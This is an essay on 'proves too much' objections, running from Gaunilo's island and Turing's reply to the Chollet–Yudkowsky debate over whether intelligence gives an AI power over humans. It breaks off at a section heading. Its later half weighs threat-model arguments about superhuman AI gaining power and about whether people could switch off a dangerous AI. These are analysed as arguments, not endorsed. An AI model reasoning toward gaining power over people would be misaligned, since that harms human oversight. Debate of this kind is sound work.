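# "Proves too much" objections against optimistic and sceptical arguments about AI

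## What it means for an argument to prove too much

Some people doubt that a highly intelligent AI system would be dangerous because they doubt that intelligence gives anyone power. They point out that many brilliant people control very little, and that powerful people are often not brilliant. People who worry about AI answer that the same reasoning would imply that humans have no power over chimpanzees, when in fact humans decide how much forest chimpanzees have left.

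That answer is a *proves-too-much objection*, the claim that an argument's reasoning, applied elsewhere, leads to a conclusion known to be false. The argument being criticised is the *target argument*, and the other case to which the critic applies its reasoning, here humans and chimpanzees, is the *parallel case*. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* collects descriptions of the objection from nineteenth-century textbooks of logic and rhetoric, one of which includes the saying "he that proves too much, proves nothing".

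### The logical form

Let R be the reasoning of the target argument, C its conclusion, and C* the matching conclusion about the parallel case. The objection then runs:

1. If R establishes C, R equally establishes C*.
2. C* is false.
3. So R does not establish C*.
4. So R does not establish C.

Step 3 follows from step 2 because nothing can establish a falsehood. Step 4 follows from steps 1 and 3. Most disagreement is about step 1, especially the word "equally".

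What is wrong with R depends on what the critic grants. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. Because C* is false, a critic who grants that R is valid will conclude that one of its premises is false, while a critic who grants the premises will conclude that R is invalid. Mizrahi also describes a weaker charge against arguments that offer some support for a conclusion without guaranteeing it. In these cases C* is merely implausible, and the critic concludes that the premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. Most arguments about the future of AI are of this kind, so a critic can usually show only that the reasoning is incomplete.

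Two arguments can have the same form even though only one of them is sound. For example, every dog is a mammal and Rex is a dog, so Rex is a mammal. If we replace Rex with a goldfish, the conclusion is false, but the argument about Rex is still sound because Rex is a dog and the goldfish is not. Mizrahi's outline of the objection moves too quickly from a false premise in the parallel argument to a false premise in the target argument. That inference is safe only if whatever supports the premises in one case supports them equally well in the other. A defender of the target argument will therefore look for a *relevant difference*, a feature that only one of the cases has and that explains why the reasoning holds in the target case but not in the parallel one.

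Even when the objection succeeds, the argument's conclusion may still be true. Suppose someone argues that Paris must be the capital of France because it is the largest French city. By that reasoning, New York would be the capital of the United States. The argument is bad, but Paris is still the capital of France. Likewise, showing that the argument "intelligence does not confer power" proves too much removes one reason for thinking that an intelligent AI would be harmless. It does not establish that such an AI would gain power, which requires separate evidence.

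### Gaunilo's island

The classic example comes from the eleventh century, when Anselm, a monk who later became archbishop of Canterbury, tried to prove by thought alone that God exists. He took God to be a being so great that no one can conceive of a greater one. He argued that even a fool who denies God understands those words, so the being exists at least in the fool's understanding. But it is greater to exist in reality as well than to exist in the understanding alone. If the being existed only in the understanding, one could therefore conceive of a greater being, the same one existing in reality. That contradicts the definition, so the being exists in reality.

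In *In Behalf of the Fool*, Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, answered Anselm's proof of God's existence by applying similar reasoning to a lost island, uninhabited and richer in delights than any other country. Anyone who hears the island described understands the description, so the island exists in the understanding. It is more excellent to exist in reality too, so the island must exist, since otherwise any real country would be more excellent than it. Gaunilo wrote that if a man offered him this proof, he would think the man was joking, or else not know which of them was the greater fool.

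*Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* (Speaks, 2005), a set of lecture notes on the exchange, puts the objection in the form given above: if Anselm's proof were sound, there would be a sound proof that the greatest conceivable island exists; there is no such proof; so Anselm's is not sound. Gaunilo still accepted C while rejecting R. He was a Catholic, as Anselm remarked in reply, and he praised the rest of Anselm's book.

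Gaunilo also tried to identify Anselm's mistake. He thought Anselm should have shown that the being really exists before drawing conclusions from its greatness. Later philosophers have placed the mistake in other steps or denied that there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* cites Bertrand Russell's observation that it is easier to feel sure such proofs are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. A parallel argument is useful to someone in that position because it doesn't require them to identify the mistake.

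Anselm replied that his reasoning applies only to God. He argued that we can conceive of anything with a beginning, an end or parts as not existing, and that an island has all three. The being than which we can conceive nothing greater has none of them, so he concluded that we cannot conceive of it as not existing.

The difference is real, but it fails as a defence of the proof above because no step of that proof mentions beginnings or parts, so every step about the island remains as plausible as it was. The difference helps more with a second proof of Anselm's, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm* sets out separately. That proof rests on the premise that a being that cannot fail to exist is greater than one that might not have existed.

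In 1974, Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, gave a better-targeted reply. He argued that "the greatest conceivable island" is an incoherent idea, because whatever makes an island great, one can always conceive of an island with more of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of abundant fruit and contrasts it with knowledge, which has a maximum, because a being that knows every truth cannot know more. Here the defender identifies a particular step, in which the hearer forms a coherent idea of the thing, and gives a reason why it holds for God but fails for the island.

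It has not ended the argument. Danielyan's *On behalf of St Anselm* reports Brian Garrett's rejoinder that the qualities that make an island great do have maximum values when properly understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that past a certain point more palm trees only overcrowd an island, and that there may well be a best possible balance among an island's good features. It also avoids the difficulty by replacing the island with the greatest conceivable score on a test that has a maximum score. This has a ceiling, as knowledge does, yet nobody would accept by pure thought that such a score exists in reality. A relevant difference can therefore answer one parallel case without answering another.

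### Turing and other people's minds

The mathematician Alan Turing made a similar argument about machines in 1950. He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. One objection he considered came from the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it.

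Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same reasoning, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. Anyone who applies the argument consistently will end up a solipsist, sure of no mind except their own. Turing observed that, in practice, people politely assume that everyone thinks instead of continuing to argue the point.

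Turing did not claim to have refuted solipsism, and even allowed that it might be the most logical view to hold, but he relied on Jefferson to reject it. So a critic need not always show that C* is false; it can be enough that the person who offers the target argument rejects C*. J. W. Gilbart, one of the textbook writers Mizrahi quotes, included this idea in 1857 when he defined an argument that proves too much as one that would also prove points neither party to the dispute admits. The weakness of relying on an opponent's beliefs is that the opponent may change them. A convinced solipsist could agree with everything Turing said and still keep the argument.

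A more promising defence is that other people have brains and bodies like one's own, which gives a reason to credit them with thoughts that does not apply to a computer. That may be right, but it is a new argument. The old one went directly from "nobody else can feel what it feels" to "nobody else can know that it thinks". The new one depends on a *missing premise*, an unstated assumption that the target argument must add to escape the parallel case. Here the premise is roughly that likeness to a human brain is what counts as evidence of a mind. Once it is stated, people can argue about it directly. Turing's reply is not evidence that any machine thinks.

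### The objection in debates about AI

Scott Alexander's *Proving Too Much* (2013), a post on a blog that many people concerned about AI read, did much to popularise the phrase in these debates. Its first example is a believer who argues that one cannot be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. Alexander answers that, by the same reasoning, one cannot disbelieve in Bigfoot either. He likes the technique because it is quick. A debater can produce in a minute an argument whose real fault takes far longer to explain, but a good parallel case lets the opponent answer at once.

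Readers who commented on Alexander's post were less sure. One pointed out that the objection shows that an argument has a flaw but not where the flaw is. Another wrote that it always relies on an analogy and is only as good as that analogy. A commenter who disliked the technique added that the proper response is often to draw a subtle distinction between two cases, which an audience will tend to hear as an excuse. That worry seems fair, since the quick objection will persuade the audience if the defender of a sound argument needs ten minutes to explain a relevant difference.

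Critics of AI risk arguments use the technique in the form of a *parody*, a copy of an argument with its subject changed so that the conclusion becomes absurd. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has argued for instance that a standard case for AI risk would count against corporations as well. People worried about AI answer with *counter-parodies*, which make the same move against optimistic or sceptical arguments. Three of those arguments come up again and again:

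- Intelligence does not confer power, so a very intelligent AI need not be a powerful one; but then human intelligence should have given people no power over chimpanzees, a comparison that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put to the AI researcher François Chollet.
- People can simply switch off a dangerous AI; but then they should have been able to switch off the worms, viruses and botnets that damage or hijack computers.
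- A language model only predicts the next word, so it cannot do much; but then a brain, whose cells only pass signals to one another, cannot do much either.

A *language model* is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns "Paris" a high probability. To write, the program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

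The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers inside the model, which developers set by training it on *next-token prediction*. They run the model over text and, at each point, compare its probabilities with the token that comes next. If the model gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log p (natural logarithm), which is zero when p is 1, about 0.1 when p is 0.9, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training procedure then shifts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens.

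Current models go through further training by *reinforcement learning*. The model produces whole answers or attempts whole tasks, and each attempt is scored by a person, a second model, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The procedure then adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model still produces one token at a time, but this stage doesn't need existing text for it to match. A token becomes more probable because it was part of an attempt that scored well.

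## How to test whether the objection succeeds

Each of the counter-parodies above takes a sentence to state, but judging one takes longer. While copying an argument, a critic may overstate its conclusion or lose one of its premises, and the case to which the critic applies it may really be different. Five steps catch most of these mistakes:

1. Write out the target argument and fix its strength.
2. Write the parallel argument, which applies the same reasoning to the parallel case, with the same premises and the same strength.
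3. Check that the parallel argument's conclusion really is false.
4. Look for a relevant difference, and ask whether the arguer stated it beforehand or added it to escape.
5. Say what is left of the target argument.

The steps draw on the work of philosophers who study argument. Govier calls the technique "refutation by logical analogy" in *Logical Analogies* (1985), and Juthe calls it "refutation by parallel argument" in his 2008 paper of that name.

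In a dispute Govier discusses, the American editor Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, because nearly all heroin addicts began by smoking marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all heroin addicts began by drinking water.

### Step 1: Fix the strength of the argument

People who say that money does not buy happiness may mean any of four things:

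- *Never*: no amount of money makes anyone happier.
- *Usually*: most people who get more money do not become happier.
- *Not in proportion*: twice the money brings less than twice the happiness.
- *Not in this case*: this pay rise will not make this person happier.

One cheerful lottery winner refutes the first claim and leaves the other three standing. "Intelligence does not confer power" has the same four readings.

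Critics are tempted to read a claim as "never" because that version is the easiest to refute. A reader who commented on *Proving Too Much* complained that the technique often feels like an attempt to embarrass an opponent for loose wording instead of understanding what they meant. People making the argument are tempted to say "never" until somebody objects, and then retreat to "usually".

Davies (2012), in *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?*, discusses a related difficulty, which the logician C. L. Hamblin called "nailing" a fallacy. A critic must attribute a definite argument to a speaker before showing that the reasoning is bad, and sometimes the speaker hasn't made one. Juthe notes that people are often undecided about the structure of their own arguments, so a critic's reading may change how they see what they said. If the arguer is not there to ask, it is fairest to test the weakest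 reading of the argument that would still support the use they make of it. For example, "not in proportion" is too weak a claim to justify telling a poor family not to bother about money.

Podhoretz claimed that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, roughly as many as there are heroin addicts, so a marijuana smoker who never uses heroin is not a counterexample. Govier adds the conclusion Podhoretz implied, that marijuana is a dangerous drug.

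### Step 2: Build the parallel argument

Govier's rule is to keep the core of the argument and vary everything else. One of her examples comes from Penelope Leach, a British doctor who opposed group care for children under three. Defenders of group care observed that toddlers adapt and develop in it. Leach answered that a thirteen-year-old who has to run the household after her mother dies will adapt too, and nobody concludes that the arrangement is good for her. Leach kept the core of the argument, which is the step from "they cope" to "it is good for them", and changed the child's age, which is incidental.

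A critic can define an argument's core too loosely. Davies points out that every argument has the form "something, therefore something", including "Paris is in France, therefore Moscow is in Spain", which has a true premise and a false conclusion. If sharing that form were enough to refute an argument, this example would refute every other argument. Davies concludes that the method is insecure because no formal rule picks out the right form. Govier agrees that finding the core takes judgement, but she observes that formal logic does too, since someone must decide what matters in an ordinary sentence before putting it into symbols. To avoid defining the core too loosely, a critic can include everything the arguer would cite to explain why the premises support the conclusion.

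The parallel argument's premises also need about as much support as the originals had. Lancaster Thomas (2021) examines this requirement in the philosophy of religion, where critics rerun arguments for a perfectly good god as arguments for a perfectly evil one. Lancaster Thomas pictures each premise as a card on a table, which the critic flips if the parallel needs to change that premise. An argument from the order of nature to a designer needs no flipped cards, because it leaves the designer's character open. A devil version of Anselm's proof needs one, because it replaces "greater" with "worse". Each flipped card makes the parallel less convincing, unless the critic can justify the new premise about as well as the arguer justified the old one.

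Lancaster Thomas also thinks that parallels work best when they stay close to the original subject, so a devil works better than Gaunilo's island. Juthe thinks that a distant comparison is just as strong if the parts that matter correspond, but that audiences trust it less. He cites research in which listeners judged speakers who used a rebuttal by analogy to be less ethical and less competent than speakers who made the same point plainly. One of the test passages compared a ban on all whaling to giving up pork because one breed of pig is dying out.

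Heidelberger's parallel does well on this step because he replaced only marijuana, with water, and his premise is even better supported than the original.

### Step 3: Check that the conclusion really is false

Critics sometimes call a conclusion absurd when it is only unfamiliar. In 1792 the translator Thomas Taylor published *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, which mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for the rights of women by arguing that the same reasoning would give rights to animals. Many people now think that animals do have some rights, so the parody gives them no reason to reject Wollstonecraft's argument. In the comments on *Proving Too Much*, one reader offered, as a conclusion nobody would accept, that the sexual coercion of destitute women counts against private property. Another replied that communists had argued this for a couple of centuries. The objection works better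 when both sides already reject the conclusion for reasons unrelated to their dispute.

This step has an exception, because a parallel argument can be plainly bad even though its conclusion might be true. Juthe takes an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who was attacking an argument for something like a god. The argument was that people always have most reason to do what morality requires, and also always have most reason to do what will make them happiest in the long run. The two would sometimes conflict without a moral government of the universe, so there must be such a government. Mackie compared this to a general who concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength, because if it were, he would have to withdraw or lose the army, and he must not lose the army or let down his allies by withdrawing.

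Mackie's parallel succeeds because its premises obviously fail to support its conclusion. The enemy may be weak, but the general has no reason to think so. What he ought to do depends on where the enemy is, and he cannot work out where the enemy is from what he would like to be the right thing to do.

In the drug dispute there is no need for the exception. Both sides know that drinking water does not draw people towards heroin.

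### Step 4: Look for a relevant difference

Any two cases differ in some way. Juthe remarks that a defensive arguer can always reply "that's not the same thing" and name whatever difference comes to mind, even if that difference doesn't explain why the reasoning fails in one case but not the other.

Readers of *Proving Too Much* discussed the argument that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves. A critic answers that marriage must then be wrong too, because some husbands beat their wives. One reader replied that a wife, unlike a slave, can leave. Where wives can leave, this difference is relevant because it helps to explain why the beatings count against slavery itself. Marriages also begin with a ceremony, but that difference is irrelevant because it doesn't help to explain this.

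When an arguer keeps naming irrelevant differences, Juthe suggests asking for the general rule behind the argument. He cites an editorial in a Swedish newspaper about a proposal to let the government monitor internet use. Supporters of such proposals often say that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. The newspaper asked why, then, most people lock the lavatory door. A supporter could answer that lavatories and the internet are different. But if the critic treats the lavatory as a counterexample to the rule "whoever has nothing to hide should not mind being watched", the supporter has to produce a better rule. They might make an exception for natural needs, and the critic can then ask why private conversation is not one of them.

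A difference between the two cases counts for more if the arguer mentioned it before hearing the objection. Once people know which case they have to exclude, they can nearly always find a rule that excludes it, so the fact that the rule does so is no evidence for it. A rule stated beforehand could have failed. Anselm pointed out that islands have parts only after Gaunilo had used an island in his objection. *An evaluative ontological argument* (Kearns, 2026) offers a new proof based on claims about what it would be better for there to be, and also considers parodies of that proof.

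A difference that the arguer points out only after the objection may still be the right one. The person arguing against slavery probably knew all along that slaves cannot leave and did not think it needed saying. It is sensible to treat the amended version as a new argument and test it on cases other than the one that prompted the change. Lancaster Thomas holds that the critic must first give the parallel argument's premises similar support. The arguer must then explain why the original premises deserve more belief.

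Everyone drinks water, so drinking it does not distinguish heroin addicts from other people. Suppose 95% of heroin addicts had smoked marijuana, but only 30% of other people had. Marijuana smokers would then be more likely than non-smokers to be addicts. There is no such link for water, because both figures are 100%. This difference between water and marijuana is relevant, but Podhoretz's passage, as Govier quotes it, mentions only the addicts.

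It also leaves Podhoretz open to a second parallel. People who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who do not, but only because more of them smoke. Podhoretz would have to show that no similar common cause, such as a taste for risk or a dealer who sells both drugs, explains why the same people use marijuana and heroin.

### Step 5: Say what is left

There are four possible verdicts on the target argument:

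| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Refuted | The parallel argument keeps the premises and the strength, it is clearly bad, and there is no relevant difference. |
| In need of a missing premise | There is a relevant difference, but the arguer left it out. |
| Weakened | The arguer claimed only that the reasoning is usually right, and the parallel case is one of its failures. |
| Untouched | The critic changed a premise or the strength, failed to show that the parallel argument is bad, or overlooked a difference that the arguer had already stated. |

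Podhoretz's argument needs two missing premises: that marijuana use is much more common among heroin addicts than among other people, and that no common cause explains the link. Even with both, it would support less than he claimed. Some addicts would presumably have started using heroin anyway, so marijuana would not have led every addict to heroin.

Arguers can abuse this verdict, because adding the right premise can rescue any argument. Davies observes that anyone can make an argument valid by adding "if the premise is true, then so is the conclusion". A useful missing premise is one that people can check without first settling the conclusion. They could check the first of Podhoretz's two missing premises by surveying marijuana use among people who have never tried heroin.

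Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat an incomplete argument as worthless. One reader of *Proving Too Much* noticed that the reply about marriage can itself prove too much. If that reply were enough to dismiss the argument about slavery altogether, violence could never count against any institution.

### Arguments that are only probable

Many good arguments hold only most of the time, so a critic who looks for an exception will find one. Another reader of *Proving Too Much* imagined a father who tells his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She answers that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. Her example refutes the claim that all criminals are bad influences. But, as someone replied, criminals are presumably bad influences more often than other people are, so the boyfriend's crimes are still some evidence. The father could strengthen his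 case by naming the crimes, since robbing liquor stores is different from breaking unjust laws to protest against them, as King did.

Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, use probability to explain why two arguments of the same form can differ so much in strength. One of their examples is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Another is that a drug is not toxic because tests have found no toxic effects. Both arguments rest on an absence of evidence to the contrary, but the second can be a good one. How good it is depends on the test:

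P(safe | no effect) = P(no effect | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(no effect | safe) × P(safe) + P(no effect | toxic) × P(toxic)]

The left-hand side is the probability that the drug is safe, given that the test found no toxic effect. Suppose the drug is as likely to be safe as toxic before the test, and 90% of safe drugs show no toxic effect in the test. If the test detects 90% of toxic drugs, a clean result raises the probability that the drug is safe from 50% to 90%. If it detects only 10% of them, a clean result leaves the probability at 50%, because toxic drugs pass as often as safe ones.

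Hahn and Oaksford say the ghost argument is weak because tests are poor at detecting ghosts and ghosts were unlikely to begin with. Neither is a reason to distrust a well-designed drug trial. In a second paper, *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, they apply the same analysis to circular arguments and to "slippery slope" arguments, which warn that one step will lead to a much worse one. Both types share their structure with arguments that people widely accept, so Hahn and Oaksford blame the content of the bad examples.

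If a kind of argument is only meant to be right most of the time, one parallel case where it fails is weak evidence against it. A critic needs to know how often arguments of that kind have been right.

### How selection can distort a record

Suppose people have used one form of argument to make many predictions, and consider two hypotheses about it. Either the form is informative, and its predictions come true 80% of the time, or it is no better than tossing a coin. A critic produces a list of ten predictions, of which three came true and seven did not. The probability of that sequence of results is:

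- if the form is informative, 0.8³ × 0.2⁷, or about 0.0000066;
- if it is no better than a coin, 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098.

The first number divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the results favour one hypothesis over the other. Here it is about 0.0067, so the results count by about 149 to 1 against the hypothesis that the form is informative. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give that hypothesis a probability of less than 1%.

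But suppose the critic was collecting mistakes and left out ten other predictions that came true. The full record is then 13 right out of 20. Each correct prediction multiplies the ratio by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, so the ten missing ones multiply it by about 110. The ratio becomes about 0.74, and the same person should now give the informative hypothesis a probability of about 42%. The seven failures still count against the argument, but the case against it looked overwhelming only because the critic left out its successes.

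A critic with enough predictions to choose from can make even a good form of argument look unreliable. If people use a form that is right 80% of the time to make 1,000 predictions, about 200 will fail. A list of those 200 failures would look bad, but readers could not work out the success rate from it without knowing about the other 800 predictions. This can happen without dishonesty, because a confident prediction that turned out wrong makes a better story than one that turned out right. A defender who lists only successes makes the form look more reliable than it is.

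The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes the "pessimistic induction", the argument that scientists will eventually abandon today's theories because they abandoned many successful theories in the past. Critics have objected that the best-known list of abandoned theories is not a random sample, because its compiler picked theories that suited the argument.

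The remedy is to choose the predictions without looking at how they turned out, for example by taking every prediction that a particular magazine printed over ten years. It also helps to decide in advance what will count as correct. In the record of 20, changing one vague prediction from "wrong" to "right" raises the ratio from 0.74 to almost 3, so the record then favours the informative hypothesis. Predictions that copy one another also need care, because ten people repeating one expert's forecast provide little more evidence than the expert did alone. Anyone who cites a list of failed predictions about language models should be able to say how its compiler dealt with each of these problems.

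## "Intelligence does not confer power" and the chimpanzee comparison

In 2017 François Chollet, who wrote the machine-learning tool Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical process in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until machines are far more intelligent than people. Chollet argued that this will not happen, partly because intelligence alone does not make anyone powerful.

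Chollet's evidence was the lives of very clever people. If the brain were what mattered most, he wrote, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable "and would take over the world". Because they do neither, he concluded that exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, bring "proportionally exceptional power over your circumstances". Yudkowsky quoted these passages in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published in December 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

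Chollet explained this by arguing that intelligence is *situational*, meaning that what a brain can do depends on the body, upbringing and culture that go with it. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days. A clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". For the same reason, he thought an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more today than a clever person does.

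The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had defended a similar view a year earlier in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website, Idle Words. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, about machines that become far more intelligent than people and overpower them. Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study the cat for years, but he could not make it go in if it did not want to. Cegłowski expected the objection that Hawking was disabled, and replied that a new AI would also lack a body and would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. He then replaced Hawking with Einstein, whom he described as burly and muscular. Einstein could try force, but force has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat could put up a good fight.

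Groups of people can fail too. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns mounted on trucks set out to massacre the emus that were troubling farmers. The emus scattered, and the soldiers lost what people now call the Emu War. Cegłowski's last example was a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around smoking cannabis and playing the computer game World of Warcraft. He suggested that an AI might be just as unambitious.

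### Keeping intelligence and power apart

A careless definition can make intelligence the same thing as power, which settles by accident whether one confers the other. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that by this definition nobody has ever been more intelligent than Stalin.

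Here, *intelligence* means the ability to solve problems and *power* means the ability to change the world or control others, which leaves open whether one leads to the other. Some sceptics object that this definition of intelligence still treats it as a single quantity. The technology writer Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and adds that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

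The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, answers this objection with a counter-parody in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It borrows from a tongue-in-cheek paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size, like intelligence, has many dimensions. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide is longer than a person but much thinner, and a hot-air balloon is enormous but weighs little. Yet a jumbo jet is larger than a human by any sensible measure. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

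The chimpanzee comparison shows that a quantity with many dimensions can still support comparisons when the gap is large enough, but it does not show that AI systems will be ahead on every dimension. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) predicts that AI will combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. The power of such a system would depend on which abilities it had.

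### The chimpanzee reply

Yudkowsky holds that anyone who argues against superhuman intelligence must explain why the argument does not also rule out humans who far outperform chimpanzees. In response to the argument from high-IQ people, he asks why we cannot likewise infer that no human can walk on the Moon from the fact that the smartest chimpanzees are not building rockets.

Written out, Chollet's argument and the parallel argument look like this:

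- The most intelligent humans are not much more powerful than other humans. So a being more intelligent than any human would not be much more powerful than humans are.
- The most intelligent chimpanzees are not much more powerful than other chimpanzees. So a being more intelligent than any chimpanzee would not be much more powerful than chimpanzees are.

The premise about chimpanzees is at least as well supported as the one about humans, since no chimpanzee, however clever, has done much to change the world. The parallel argument's conclusion is false, and Chollet would agree. The reply therefore does well on the tests that such arguments most often fail.

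Yudkowsky uses the same reply against other parts of the essay. Chollet points out that a brain is only one piece of a system that includes a body, an environment and other people. Yudkowsky answers that this is also true of chimpanzees, and it did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. Chollet also suggests that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky asks why that does not prove that humans cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees.

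Chollet's argument from clever humans to AI relies on an unstated premise, that the differences among people show how much difference greater intelligence could make. Yudkowsky challenges this premise with his other counterexample, the Go program AlphaGo Zero. People have developed the strategy of Go, a board game, over many generations, and the earlier program AlphaGo started with a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, and after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any person. Yudkowsky observes that no human could have reinvented the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the masters, not even John von Neumann, a mathematician whose colleagues thought him almost superhumanly quick. The best that any human can do is therefore a poor guide to the best that a machine can do.

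AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence about power because it could only play Go. Go also suits machines unusually well, since a program can play against itself as often as its computers allow and the rules always determine who won. Nobody can practise running a country that way. Yudkowsky anticipates that someone might distinguish Go from tasks like governing, but he sees no reason to think the distinction is sharp, because human civilisation also had to teach itself.

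Chollet and Cegłowski do not always make the same claim, and the chimpanzee case does not affect all their claims equally. They could mean any of these:

- Intelligence never confers power.
- Intelligence does not confer power in proportion.
- Differences in intelligence among people make little difference to their power.
- An agent's power depends on what society lets it do.

### "Intelligence never confers power"

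The claim that intelligence never confers power is false if intelligence played any part in humans' control over chimpanzees. A reader commenting on *Against intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that "intelligence is not very useful" is a much more extreme position than "intelligence won't solve everything", because anyone who holds it must explain our species' success some other way. The leading alternative explanation is culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations.

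Neither Chollet nor Cegłowski needs to claim that intelligence never confers power. Chollet qualified his claim with "on its own" and "proportionally", so refuting "never" does not answer him. Cegłowski's animal examples show only that the more intelligent side sometimes loses, and they are weaker evidence even for that than they seem. A cat can refuse to enter a carrier, but people decide where it lives, what it eats and whether it has kittens.

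MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (January 2017) answers the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Mosquitoes seemed safe because they fly fast and lay thousands of eggs, but researchers have learned to give males a gene that makes them father only sons, who inherit it and do the same. In principle, the females eventually become too few to sustain the population.

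In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace gives an example that counts against this as a general rule. Grace points out that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, but do not rule them and have no obviously greater control over the environment. Elephants and gnats have encountered each other many times. Repetition seems to help a species only if it can invent new methods between encounters and remember the ones that worked.

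Both sides choose their examples selectively. The comparisons with chimpanzees, rats and mosquitoes all illustrate the power of humans. Comparing other pairs of animals would turn up many more cases like the elephant and the gnat, because the more intelligent species has usually not come to rule the other. But in at least one case, ours, the more intelligent species did gain overwhelming power, which is enough to refute the claim that intelligence never confers it.

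### "Intelligence does not confer power in proportion"

This is closest to what Chollet wrote, but it is hard to test because intelligence has no agreed unit. IQ cannot serve as one because it only measures how people compare with each other. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually let 15 points stand for one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. A score of 130 therefore places someone well above average, but does not mean they are 30% more intelligent than the average person.

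Brain size is a rough alternative. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but humans are far more than three times as powerful, and a disproportion in that direction should worry people. Yudkowsky makes a related argument from evolution. Our ancestors' brains kept growing over the last few million years, even though brains use a lot of energy. He infers that each increase in size brought larger benefits than the one before, presumably because the "software" in those brains was also improving.

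The chimpanzee case is compatible with the claim that power is "not in proportion" to intelligence, but that claim is reassuring only if it means that, from the human level upwards, more intelligence brings less and less additional power. Chollet has since given a reason to believe this. In posts from March 2026, quoted by the economist Noah Smith in his newsletter, Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. He compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder, where further improvement hardly matters once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

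If Chollet is right, the two cases differ in a relevant way. Humans outdid chimpanzees that were far from the bound, but AI would have little room to outdo humans, who are close to it. The passages that Yudkowsky answered in 2017 relied on a different limit, the environment, so the bound is best treated as a new argument that needs its own evidence. Chollet allows that individual people are not quite at the bound and that machines will be faster and have perfect memories, but he thinks people can get most of those benefits from external tools.

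The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar idea to particular tasks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that machines far outplay people at chess, where speed matters a lot. But they argue that in many other tasks much of the error is *irreducible*, because it comes from randomness in the world that no amount of thinking can remove. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

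The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. In 1980 the best forecasters anyone knew of were professional pundits. Later the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and then teams, and later teams with software, improved on them. Anyone who said at any of those stages that forecasting had reached its limit would have been wrong. The group compares placing the limit at the human level to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that nothing in the universe can go faster.

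That comparison is itself a proves-too-much objection, and a fairly good one. It shows that "nobody has done better yet" is a bad reason to believe in a limit, but it doesn't rule out a nearby limit. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have little room left for improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for saying in advance what would count against them, namely AI forecasters that are clearly better than the best human teams.

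### "Differences in intelligence among people make little difference"

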